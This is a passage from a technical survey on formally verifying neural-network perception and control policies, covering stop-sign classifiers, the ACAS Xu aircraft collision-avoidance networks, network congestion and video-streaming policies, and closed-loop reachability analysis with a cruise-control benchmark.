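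Engineers must also decide how wide the range should be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) cites earlier work that based its requirements on image changes that do not impair human vision. It adds that this approach does not connect the requirements to the whole system's safety objectives. For example, a person may cope easily with changes across a 5° range, but that range may still be narrower than the one the car will encounter.

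All of these properties start from a recorded image with a known label. They can express the camera requirement and much of the light and blur requirement, but only for photographed stop signs. The recognition requirement applies to every stop sign.

### A second network as the precondition

An early way to cover unphotographed scenes was to train a network to recognise the condition. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied this idea to a network developed by Audi, which reads camera images and computes the next point for a car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Their method has four steps:

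1. People label training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. Engineers train a small classifier, the input characteriser, to reproduce those labels. Its input is not the image but the values of neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers.
3. They record the range of values that each of these neurons takes on the training images. They sometimes also record the range of differences between adjacent neurons, because separate ranges can be too loose.
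4. The verifier searches within these ranges for neuron values that make the characteriser answer "bends right" and the Audi network answer "far left".

If the search finds no counterexample, the property holds for every image whose neuron values stay within the recorded ranges. A monitor in the car must check these values for each new image and give a warning if any falls outside its range. Because the verifier analyzes only the last few layers, the method can be used on a network far too large to verify starting from the pixels.

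Cheng and colleagues proved the far-left property under these conditions, using data from one segment of a German motorway. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspected that the network itself was the main reason. They also tried to train a characteriser for traffic in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. They explain that the network's last layers discard information that the output does not need.

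The last layers of a sign classifier should retain information about stop signs, so this method can express the recognition requirement that the label is "stop" whenever the characteriser detects a stop sign. However, the characteriser and the classifier's output would depend on the same neurons. If the earlier layers miss a sign, the characteriser will probably miss it too, and the proof will not cover that image.

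Xie and colleagues avoid this dependence by using a separate specification network g that reads the image itself. Their version of the stop-sign rule is

for all x, g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate",

where f is the network that drives the car. Both networks become part of one large formula, which they check with a modified version of an existing verifier. The verifier has to reason about both networks from the pixels up, so they must be small. For traffic signs, the images had 16 × 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three of five.

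Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property than the driving rule. It requires the classifier to assign an image to a given class whenever the specification network does, for every possible image, including noise. On traffic signs, the verifier proved the property for all 50 pairs of networks. On handwritten digits, it found counterexamples for 49 pairs and ran out of time on the other. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the sign images explains the difference. The property would also hold vacuously if the specification network never assigned any image to the class.

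A specification network can also limit a property to realistic images. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and does so poorly when the input is unlike its training data. They required the classifier to be confident only on images that the autoencoder reproduced well. The resulting counterexamples looked like plausible digits, whereas those from a property without the autoencoder were often random noise. An autoencoder could also help to express SMIRK's requirement to reject unfamiliar images, through a property that the label must not be "stop" if the autoencoder reproduces the image badly.

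### Can an unverified network support a proof?

One objection to both methods is that the proof depends on another network that nobody has verified. Cheng and colleagues reply that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows the condition but the characteriser misses it. This assumes that the main network behaved safely on all the images used to train the characteriser.

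This figure can mislead when the condition is rare. Suppose that 1% of images show a stop sign and the characteriser misses a tenth of them. Then γ is 0.001 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.9%, but the proof covers only 90% of the images that show a stop sign. With a characteriser that never detected a stop sign, the guarantee would still hold with probability 99%, even though the proof would be vacuous. The share of stop-sign images that the characteriser misses is a more useful figure.

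Xie and colleagues reply that engineers should train the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably give it a different architecture, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. This is a better answer, but it changes the purpose of the proof. If the property holds, the classifier can miss a stop sign only when the specification network misses it too, so the classifier's miss rate is no higher than the specification network's. But engineers can estimate the specification network's rate only by testing it on labelled images, and they could test the classifier on the same images without any proof.

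The proof is more valuable if the reference network has had far more testing than any single manufacturer could afford, or if engineers reuse it for many versions of a classifier. However, the classifier must output "stop" whenever the reference network does, including when the reference gives a false alarm, so a classifier that is better than the reference at ignoring red advertisements would fail verification.

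### Vision-language models and image generators

Training a recogniser for every condition takes a lot of labelling. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that measures how well text fits an image. Their properties compare how well different concepts fit, for example "if the label is 'truck', the image fits 'wheels' better than 'ears'". For a stop sign, a property could be "if the label is 'stop', the image fits 'octagonal' better than 'triangular'".

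CLIP represents images and captions as lists of 512 numbers. Mangal and colleagues averaged the lists for several captions about a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get a direction that stands for it. They then trained a linear map from the internal representation of ResNet18, an image classifier, to CLIP's. This map makes comparing two concepts a linear inequality over ResNet18's 512 internal numbers. ResNet18's last layer is also linear, so a solver could check each property within a few seconds. This is only possible because the verifier starts from the internal numbers, as in Cheng and colleagues' method, and ignores the layers that produce them.

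The range of internal numbers came from a dataset of images in ten everyday classes. The properties held only in small regions, and a few regions satisfied all of them only because each contained a single point. The map was also imperfect. ResNet18 mistook one plane for a ship and CLIP classified it correctly, but when the researchers passed ResNet18's representation through the map, CLIP's classifier also output "ship". Mangal and colleagues accept that their proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation of the concepts. The octagon property would address part of the false-alarm requirement, since it tests whether the classifier outputs "stop" for the right reasons. The researchers' language can also express rules in the other direction, from concepts to labels.

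Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a network that generates images instead of one that recognises them. They train a variational autoencoder on front-camera images from a driving simulator. Its encoder compresses each image into a short code z, with eight numbers in one of their examples, and its decoder D turns a code back into an image. They connect the decoder to the driving controller F and verify

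for all z in C, F(D(z)) is in A,

where C is a region of codes and A is a set of acceptable actions. To build C, they take the codes of images that share a steering action, enclose them in a convex shape, and enlarge it slightly. To cover other conditions, they retrain the autoencoder with images that they have brightened, darkened or blurred as if by motion.

With this method, the recognition requirement would be that the controller brakes for every image the decoder can generate from a region of stop-sign codes. Such a region yields infinitely many images, most of which nobody has photographed. The proof does not cover real images that the decoder cannot generate. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction barely changes the controller's output, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference on the images they have but not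 on all future ones. If the decoder smoothed away a small, distant sign, part of the proof would apply to images of an empty road.

The choice of C also matters, because the formal definition groups images by the action the controller itself chooses. If a controller drove past every stop sign, those images would go into the "drive on" group, and the controller could pass. To express the stop-sign rule, an engineer would have to group the images by what the simulator placed in the scene.

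### Patterns of active neurons

Preconditions can also come from the activity inside the classifier. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for an alternative to properties that cover small regions around training images. In one example, a genuine MNIST test image of a 1 was at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5294 from its nearest training image, while an adversarial image that the network labelled 8 was only 0.2 from the same training image. Any region around the training image large enough to include the genuine 1 would also include the adversarial image, so no verifier could prove the network robust over such a region. For every digit, even the closest two images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

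Their precondition is a neural activation pattern, a list of neurons that must be active (with a positive value) and neurons that must be inactive. To build one for stop signs, an engineer would run all the training images of stop signs through the network and count how often each neuron is active. A parameter δ sets how consistent a neuron must be to enter the list. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, neuron A is active on all of them, B on 995, C on 600 and D on 3. With δ = 1, only A enters the list. With δ = 0.99, A and B must be active, D must be inactive, and C is free. A lower δ thus gives a longer list, which fewer images satisfy. The property is

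for all x that follow the pattern for "stop", F(x) = "stop".

It mentions neither a reference image nor a radius, and it needs no second network.

Geng and colleagues built such patterns for MNIST networks with four and six layers of 256 neurons. With δ = 0.99, 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%, followed the pattern for 1. The verifier proved that the network labels every input with this pattern as a 1. With δ = 1, the pattern covered 99% of these test images, but the verifier found counterexamples. With δ = 0.9, the patterns for the ten digits covered only 3% to 14% of their test images. An engineer therefore has to choose a δ low enough that the verifier can prove the property but high enough that the pattern covers a useful share of images.

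They also combined patterns with ordinary local robustness. For a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 ReLU neurons, they took seven images for which verifiers had found counterexamples. After adding a pattern with δ = 0.9, they verified six of the images at a radius of 0.012 and three at 0.12. For each image, these checks ruled out only one of the nine wrong labels. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), searched for the shortest list of neurons that still allows a proof. Its specifications used far fewer neurons than earlier patterns, and it reported verified regions several orders of magnitude larger. The regions grow because each neuron removed from the list lets in more images.

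Activation patterns are limited as specifications because they come from the network under test. A proof shows that a pattern always leads to the same label, but not that an image with that pattern depicts a stop sign. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 although its official label is 7. They think the label is wrong, and it may be, but the proof cannot show this. If a sticker made a stop sign produce the pattern for "priority road", the proof would guarantee that the network mislabels it.

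This method does not establish that every stop sign produces the right pattern, so it does not express the recognition requirement. The share of test images that follow the pattern gives only a statistical estimate of how often stop signs produce it. The method may be more useful while the car is driving. Checking whether a new image follows a verified pattern takes one run of the network, and if it does, every image with that pattern is guaranteed to receive the same label.

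### Weighing how serious an error is

The serious-errors requirement needs a more detailed postcondition, and it can be used with any of the preconditions above. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, argued that a self-driving car may safely mistake a dog for a cat, but not a tree for another car. They give each pair of labels a distance d(i, j), which is larger for worse confusions, and require

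Σⱼ d(i, j) · P(j | x) ≤ t,

where i is the true label, P(j | x) is the softmax probability that the network gives to label j, and t is a threshold. The left-hand side is the expected seriousness of the error.

Suppose the true label is "stop", confusing it with "give way" has distance 0.2 and with "priority road" distance 1, and t is 0.2. A network that gives "stop" 40%, "give way" 55% and "priority road" 5% has an expected seriousness of 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.16. This is below t, so the network passes even though its top label is wrong. A network that gives "stop" 70% and "priority road" 30% has the right top label but scores 0.3 and fails. The property penalises a network for assigning substantial probability to a dangerous answer, but it relies on the network's probabilities, which may not match how often the network is wrong.

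Softmax contains exponentials, which most verifiers at the time could not handle in a postcondition. Qin and colleagues enclosed each exponential between simpler bounds and solved the resulting problem efficiently. On CIFAR-10, for pixel changes of up to 6/255, the verifier proved the property for a share of images within 0.9 percentage points of the share on which an attack found no violation. For two networks with similar test accuracy, it proved the property on 93.5% and 84.3% of images. The preconditions were still small ℓ∞ regions around test images.

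Choosing the distances requires judgement. Qin and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and chose a threshold of 0.23 so that different vehicles would count as similar to each other, as would different animals. Similar meaning is a poor guide to danger on the road. "Stop" and "priority road" are both traffic signs, but confusing them could send a car into crossing traffic. For driving, someone who knows the hazards would have to set the distances.

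If only a few confusions are dangerous, a simpler postcondition may be enough. An engineer could require that, for all κ in [0°, 5°], "stop" or "give way" scores higher than "priority road". This property uses only linear inequalities joined by "or", which existing tools accept, and it does not depend on softmax probabilities. It is also weaker than requiring the label to stay the same, so a verifier might prove it for some signs where the stricter property fails.

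## Which rules can be checked on a single decision of a policy?

"There is a stop sign ahead" is hard to write as a precondition because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. Many policies, however, don't take pixels as input. A collision-avoidance policy for aircraft may take five numbers that any pilot would understand, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each. The rule "If the other aircraft is close and straight ahead, do not advise that the way is clear" can then be written as a few inequalities, like the rules for the toy braking policy.

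Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, point out that a network can also be small when experts choose its inputs by hand, because it doesn't have to extract useful features from raw data. Of the networks they studied, one that controls Internet traffic has 48 neurons and one that streams video has 384. A verifier can cover wide ranges of inputs to such a network, and an expert can often say what it should do across those ranges. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes that aviation start with networks of this kind. For the most critical functions, the first models would take only a few numerical inputs with fixed minimum and maximum values, which rules out images.

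Even hand-picked inputs can affect a network's decisions in unexpected ways. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) examined a network that schedules jobs on a computer cluster. Some of its input values seemed to be there only to help people visualise the cluster, yet changing them alone could lead the network to a bad decision.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one 3°. Its developers computed the best advisory for many situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns that it might not fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. They then trained neural networks to reproduce the table.

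*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified a version of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu that uses 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB of memory. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes the other five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It scores each advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

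The networks do not copy the table exactly. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a simulated encounter in which a network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoided a near collision. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this testing insufficient to rule out faults.

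Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, though Genin, Papusha and colleagues later put the number at about 50 in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Katz and colleagues do not credit the properties to an outside body. Two of the five team members, Julian and Kochenderfer, had worked on compressing the table, and the team thanks a US Federal Aviation Administration official for comments. Three of the properties are below. The last column gives the ranges in property 7, which covers every direction and heading.

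| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 5 | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | at least 55,948 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of intruder (radians, left is positive) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3.142 to 3.142 |
| Relative heading (radians) | any | at least 3.10 | −3.142 to −3.137 | −3.142 to 3.142 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | 100 to 400 | 100 to 1,200 |
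| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 0 to 400 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Required output | "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | "clear of conflict" is not the best score | "strong right" is the best score | |
| Result | proved for 41 of 45 networks | proved for all 42 networks tested | proved for the one network tested | |
| Share of full range | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 180 million | |

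Property 3 forbids a network from advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Property 5 requires it to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a property and a network, testing some properties on many networks and others on only one. The verifier proved that the property held for 130 pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. All but one of the counterexamples violate property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The other violates property 8, which says that after a "weak left" advisory, if the vertical separation is large, the network must either repeat that advisory or switch to "clear of conflict".

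### What the ten properties leave out

The shares in the table are small even when added together. No network is subject to more than five of the ten properties. The five that apply to the network for aircraft at the same altitude with no previous alert together cover about 0.07% of its input range. Property 4, which concerns a slower intruder flying directly ahead, fixes the relative heading at zero and so covers no volume. Property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, covers the full input range of one network, but the verifier timed out on it.

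Volume is a fairer measure here because most combinations of two speeds, two angles and a distance describe an encounter that could happen, although some encounters are far more common than others. It was an unfair measure for images because most possible images are noise.

The position of a region matters as much as its size. Under property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. From 1,800 feet, they meet in less than a second, and in that time an aircraft in a strong turn moves sideways by only about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, avoiding a collision depends on an advisory the network gave many seconds earlier, at a distance that property 3 does not cover. Proving the property is a useful sanity check, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft will avoid a collision.

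The postcondition also allows some unsafe behaviour. Property 3 only excludes "clear of conflict", so a network passes if it advises a turn towards the intruder's side. It also passes if it alternates between advising left and right, since each decision satisfies the rule.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out the regions in which each advisory is safe, approximated the boundaries with straight lines, and used a verifier to search for unsafe advisories. They found thousands of counterexamples in a network they had trained on a made-up collision-avoidance policy. This is not direct evidence about ACAS Xu, but it suggests that checking only a short list of hand-picked encounters can miss many unsafe advisories.

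### A network with no table to copy

Some policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. This method has no table of correct answers, so engineers have to rely on their own expectations. Cofer reports analyzing a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained this way, with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. The network had already flown in an experiment with two small aircraft. It reads eight numbers and outputs a turn rate of up to 3° per second, and it is meant to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 m from an intruder.

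The researchers wrote down what they expected in six encounters and checked each with Marabou, a successor to the Reluplex verifier. Marabou confirmed their expectation that the network always turns away from the intruder when the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. In the other five encounters, including a head-on approach, Marabou found outputs that violated their expectations.

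They also checked the minimum distance of 2,000 m, which must hold for a whole flight, by reducing it to a condition on a single decision. Suppose the intruder is exactly 2,000 m away, somewhere to the right, and both aircraft have the same speed. They checked whether the distance shrinks over the next second. If the intruder's heading is 1° to the right of the aircraft's own, a right turn of 2° brings the two closer together, whereas a left turn moves them apart. In general, the distance shrinks when the right turn is larger than the relative heading. This is a linear condition on the network's output, so a verifier can check it.

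Marabou found violations for every intruder direction that the researchers sampled. According to Cofer, the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. The researchers suspect that training rarely reached this boundary, so the network had little chance to learn what to do there.

The reduction limits which cases can be checked. An aircraft can turn by at most 3° in a second, so if the intruder's heading is 3° or more to the left, the distance will shrink whatever the network does. The researchers excluded these cases because no action could satisfy the rule, which leaves only nearly parallel courses. Two of the inputs also depend on each other through a sine, which Marabou cannot express. The researchers therefore fixed one angle in each check, and the proof about the 2,750 m encounter holds only for the angle they chose.

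### Congestion control and video streaming

Aurora is a policy that decides how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Sending too fast overloads the network and loses data, and sending too slowly wastes capacity. Eliyahu and colleagues studied a version that reads three statistics for each of its last ten decisions:

- **Latency gradient:** whether delays are growing or shrinking.
- **Latency ratio:** the current delay divided by the shortest delay so far.
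- **Sending ratio:** the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive.

A positive output raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The rule that excellent conditions must not lead to a lower sending rate therefore requires the output to be at least 0 whenever every latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, every latency ratio is between 1 and 1.01, and every sending ratio is 1. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) reports that earlier work had shown that Aurora breaks this rule. Eliyahu and colleagues also checked the rule that Aurora should slow down if delays stay low but every sending ratio is at least 2, meaning that at least half the packets fail to arrive. The verifier found a case in which Aurora keeps the same rate.

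A single wrong decision may not matter much here, so both teams also checked a weaker rule, that Aurora must eventually raise its rate if conditions stay excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues report a counterexample in which the policy keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum. But Amir and colleagues report a proof of the same rule, showing that while conditions stay excellent, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate.

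These results cannot both be right for the same network and the same rule. Amir and colleagues say they kept the earlier formulation of the rule, so the conflict may come from a difference between the two trained networks or from an error in one of the studies. Someone who read only the first study would think much worse of Aurora than someone who read only the second.

Pensieve chooses the picture quality for the next few seconds of a streamed video. Its inputs include the amount of video already downloaded, recent download times and recent network speeds. Kazak and colleagues wrote two rules for situations in which the right choice seems obvious:

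- If one segment of video is left, the buffer is fairly full, and recent segments arrived quickly in high quality, choose the highest quality.
- If the buffer is almost empty and recent segments arrived slowly in low quality, choose the lowest quality.

Pensieve broke both. In 55 of the counterexamples to the high-quality rule, it chose the lowest quality of all.

Download time multiplied by network speed should equal the segment's size, but the verifier could not express this product. Kazak and colleagues instead fixed the download times and allowed only realistic speeds, running 160 separate checks for each rule. These checks were enough to find violations, but even if all of them had succeeded, they would not have proved the rule for other download times.

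The limits in such rules are also partly arbitrary. Eliyahu and colleagues call their choice of constants, such as 0.01, "fairly ad hoc". One remedy is to search for the value at which the verdict changes, as with the speed limit of 2/15 for the toy braking policy. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents a tool that automates this search. Amir and colleagues instead searched over the output to find how large a wrong decrease in Aurora's sending rate could be, which is more informative for an operator than knowing only that the rule was violated.

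### Comparing two decisions

All of the rules so far name the right action, or at least a wrong one. For most states of a computer network, nobody knows the best action in advance. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the problem by comparing two decisions of the same policy. Their tool, diffRL, checks properties of the form

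for all x in X and all s in S, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, X is a range of states, S is a set of small changes, f measures how the action changed, and d is the largest change allowed. They call these symbolic properties because x has no fixed value. In the terms used earlier, they are hyperproperties.

Most of their examples are robustness or monotonicity properties. For instance, an expert can require that a faster network never leads to much lower video quality, even without knowing which quality is right.

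Zangooei and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work, which they say checked properties only around fixed points. That description fits local robustness but is less fair to the Aurora rules, which cover a range of delays, and to ACAS Xu property 7, which covers the whole input space. Their method adds a way to check wide ranges of inputs when the correct action is unknown.

diffRL joins two copies of the network and lists every forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six quality levels, and the tool counts a drop of three or more as a violation, which gives six forbidden pairs, including 1440p to 480p and 720p to 240p. For each pair, a verifier searches for a state in which the first copy chooses one action and the second copy, with a slightly higher network speed, chooses the other. If it finds no such state for any pair, the property holds. Checking the pairs separately adds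 no approximation.

The tolerance makes the rule weaker than it may appear. Each check covers a rise in measured speed of at most 0.01 and passes even if the quality drops by two levels. Two such rises in a row could therefore lower the quality by four levels without breaking the property. With no tolerance, a proof for small rises would extend to large ones.

The study covered three policies:

- **Pensieve:** most checks on 60% to 80% of each input's range gave a definite answer. Violations of the network-speed rule became rarer during training but did not disappear, and some checks that had succeeded failed after further training.
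- **CMARS**, which shares out radio capacity among groups of mobile users: in a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by 0.001 moved one version from 3 units of capacity to 29, out of 30. In a smaller version, a small change under moderate load cut the allocation from 9 units to 1.
- **Aurora:** the verifiers proved all three properties on 70% of each input's range. On the full range, one verifier found violations of all three and the other two ran out of time.

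The Aurora percentages apply to each input's range separately. This version has nine inputs, so 70% of each range covers only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input combinations. The tool also trims both ends of each range, which excludes perfect conditions (the lowest possible delay and no lost packets). The proofs on 70% therefore do not cover the situation that the earlier Aurora rules were about.

The verifiers had ten minutes for each check, and timeouts became common as the ranges approached 100%. A Pensieve network with about 27,000 parameters produced roughly 45% fewer timeouts than one with 103,000, and it earned nearly the same reward in training. No verifier was best throughout. For about 60% of the checks that got an answer on the larger Pensieve network, only one of the two verifiers could decide. An engineer who wants wide coverage should probably choose a small network from the start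 and run several verifiers.

### Who decides whether a violation matters

The verifier found counterexamples to ACAS Xu property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was judged acceptable. A plausible reason is that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn after the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues do not say who made the decision or by what standard. For property 8, they could compare the network with the original table. The two disagreed, as simulations had already shown, and the team planned to retrain the network.

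Researchers who study Aurora and Pensieve have no such table and rely on their own judgement. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against taking their negative results at face value, because they changed the networks to suit the verifier and because a real system may include ordinary code that overrides the network when it makes an obvious mistake. A violation can also reflect what the designers asked for. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that Pensieve is too cautious on a fast connection because its training heavily penalises interruptions in playback, but a viewer who hates interruptions might not consider that caution a fault.

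Zangooei and colleagues suggest that if a counterexample is unrealistic, or shows behaviour that people want, engineers can narrow the precondition to exclude it. This is reasonable, because a verifier may well return a combination of inputs that never occurs. But a team that narrows the precondition after every counterexample will end up with a proof whatever the policy does, so someone outside the team would need to see the excluded cases and the reason for each. Zangooei and colleagues also acknowledge that a bad policy can pass, because a policy that always chooses the same action satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property.

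A single wrong decision may do no harm. When Aurora's output is −m, it divides its sending rate by 1 + αm, where α is a small constant. With α at 0.025, an output of −0.4 lowers the rate by about 1%. If Amir and colleagues' proof is right, the next decision will raise the rate again as long as conditions stay excellent. Eliyahu and colleagues similarly consider that one segment of low-quality video "might not be a serious issue", so they checked whole videos of up to 36 seconds. They found cases in which Pensieve chose the lowest quality for every segment after the first despite fast downloads, which a viewer would notice.

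A wrong advisory can be harmless when the other aircraft is ten miles away and fatal when it is one mile away. Advisories that are each acceptable can also be unsafe in sequence, as when left and right turns cancel out. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, note that researchers usually check the ACAS Xu networks in isolation, and they propose properties of the whole encounter instead. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already followed encounters from start to finish for similar networks. Following a whole encounter requires a model of how both aircraft move.

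## When must a policy be checked together with the system it controls?

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead, and its policy chooses an acceleration once a second. A natural rule for single decisions is that the car must brake whenever it is approaching an obstacle. A policy that always brakes at 3 m/s² obeys this rule, but the car needs 20²/(2 × 3) ≈ 67 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Now suppose the obstacle is 100 m away and the policy accelerates at 1 m/s² for one second before braking at 4 m/s². This breaks the rule, but the car stops after about 76 m, before reaching the obstacle.

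Whether a decision is dangerous depends on the path that follows it. If f gives the next state of the system, a policy π produces the path x₀, x₁ = f(x₀, π(x₀)), x₂ = f(x₁, π(x₁)) and so on. A closed-loop property is a statement about this path. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that most work on verifying networks considers single calls to the network.

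### Properties of a path

Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, distinguish safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. For control policies, the main closed-loop properties are:

- **Avoid:** no path from a set of starting states X₀ enters an unsafe set U within k steps.
- **Reach:** every path from X₀ enters a target set within k steps.
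- **Stay safe for ever:** no path from X₀ ever enters U.

A verifier cannot prove safety for ever by following paths one step at a time, because they never end. The usual proof relies on an invariant, a set I that contains X₀, does not overlap U, and satisfies

for all x in I, f(x, π(x)) is in I.

If one step cannot leave I, no number of steps can.

Suppose the car can brake at up to 4 m/s², so that it needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. The states in which the gap d is at least v²/8 form an invariant for any policy whose every acceleration a leaves enough room to stop a second later:

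d − v − a/2 ≥ (v + a)²/8.

When the car starts 60 m away and brakes at 3 m/s², its first two decisions pass this test and the third fails. After the third, the car is 13.5 m away and moving at 11 m/s. It needs 15.1 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid a crash. Speeding up when 100 m away passes, because the car then has 79.5 m left and needs 55.1 m to stop.

Engineers who have a suitable invariant need only check one decision at a time, although the check must include the equations of motion. Without an invariant, they need to analyse whole paths when harm builds up over several decisions.

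A barrier function expresses an invariant by assigning a number to each state. The number is at most 0 at every starting state and above 0 at every unsafe one, and no step takes it from 0 or below to above 0. For the car, v²/8 − d is a barrier function. A Lyapunov function is instead used to prove that the system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step, which is enough for the proof under mild conditions.

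### Reachability analysis

Without an invariant, a verifier can follow all the paths from a set of starting states at once. This method, reachability analysis, repeats four steps for each decision:

1. Take a set that contains every possible current state, such as gaps of 58 to 62 m and speeds of 19 to 21 m/s.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, using the methods that verify single decisions.
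3. Use the equations of motion to find a set containing every state that the system can pass through before the next decision.
4. Check whether this set touches the unsafe set. If it does not, use the states at the end of the interval as the starting set for the next decision.

If the computed set of reachable states does not touch the unsafe set within the time limit, the avoid property holds. If the two sets touch, the result is inconclusive, because the computed set is usually larger than the true one. Tools therefore also run simulations to look for a real violation.

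The excess can grow with every decision. Suppose a policy brakes at 1 m/s² for each m/s of speed above 16 m/s. A car at 19 m/s brakes at 3 m/s² and a car at 21 m/s brakes at 5 m/s², so a second later both are travelling at 16 m/s. Interval arithmetic combines any speed from 19 to 21 with any braking from 3 to 5, and gives a new speed of 14 to 18. This range is twice as wide as the starting range, although every car in it would actually be at 16 m/s. Better tools record how each quantity depends on the starting state. Some use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for its error. Many also split the starting set into smaller boxes.

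The analysis can also run backwards. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from all possible near collisions and traced the states that could have preceded them, one second at a time, until they reached states outside the system's range. They rounded states to a grid to make this feasible, then replayed the results on the original networks. They usually found a real near collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation was much less effective for aircraft at changing relative heights, finding an average of 0.07 near collisions in 1.5 million runs.

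### The cruise-control benchmark

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks.

One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. It reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed, and chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The lead car is travelling at about 32 m/s when it starts to brake at about 2 m/s². The property is

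for all t from 0 to 5 seconds, gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed.

The following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so the required gap is about 52 m at first and shrinks as the car slows. The actual gap starts between 79 and 100 m. All four tools proved the property in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

This proof is weak evidence that the network is a good driver, because a policy that does nothing would also pass. According to the benchmark's equations, the lead car slows to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 m in the five seconds. A car that ignored it and held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 m, so even the smallest starting gap would shrink only from 79 to 67 m, well above the required 52 m. The car would first break the rule about 1.6 seconds after the check ends. The developers of a real system would need a longer horizon or a lead car that brakes harder.

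The timing of decisions also matters. immrax treats the network as if it acted continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. On another benchmark, an inverted pendulum, this change led immrax to find a violation, while the other three tools proved the property for the network as specified.

### VerticalCAS and its pilot

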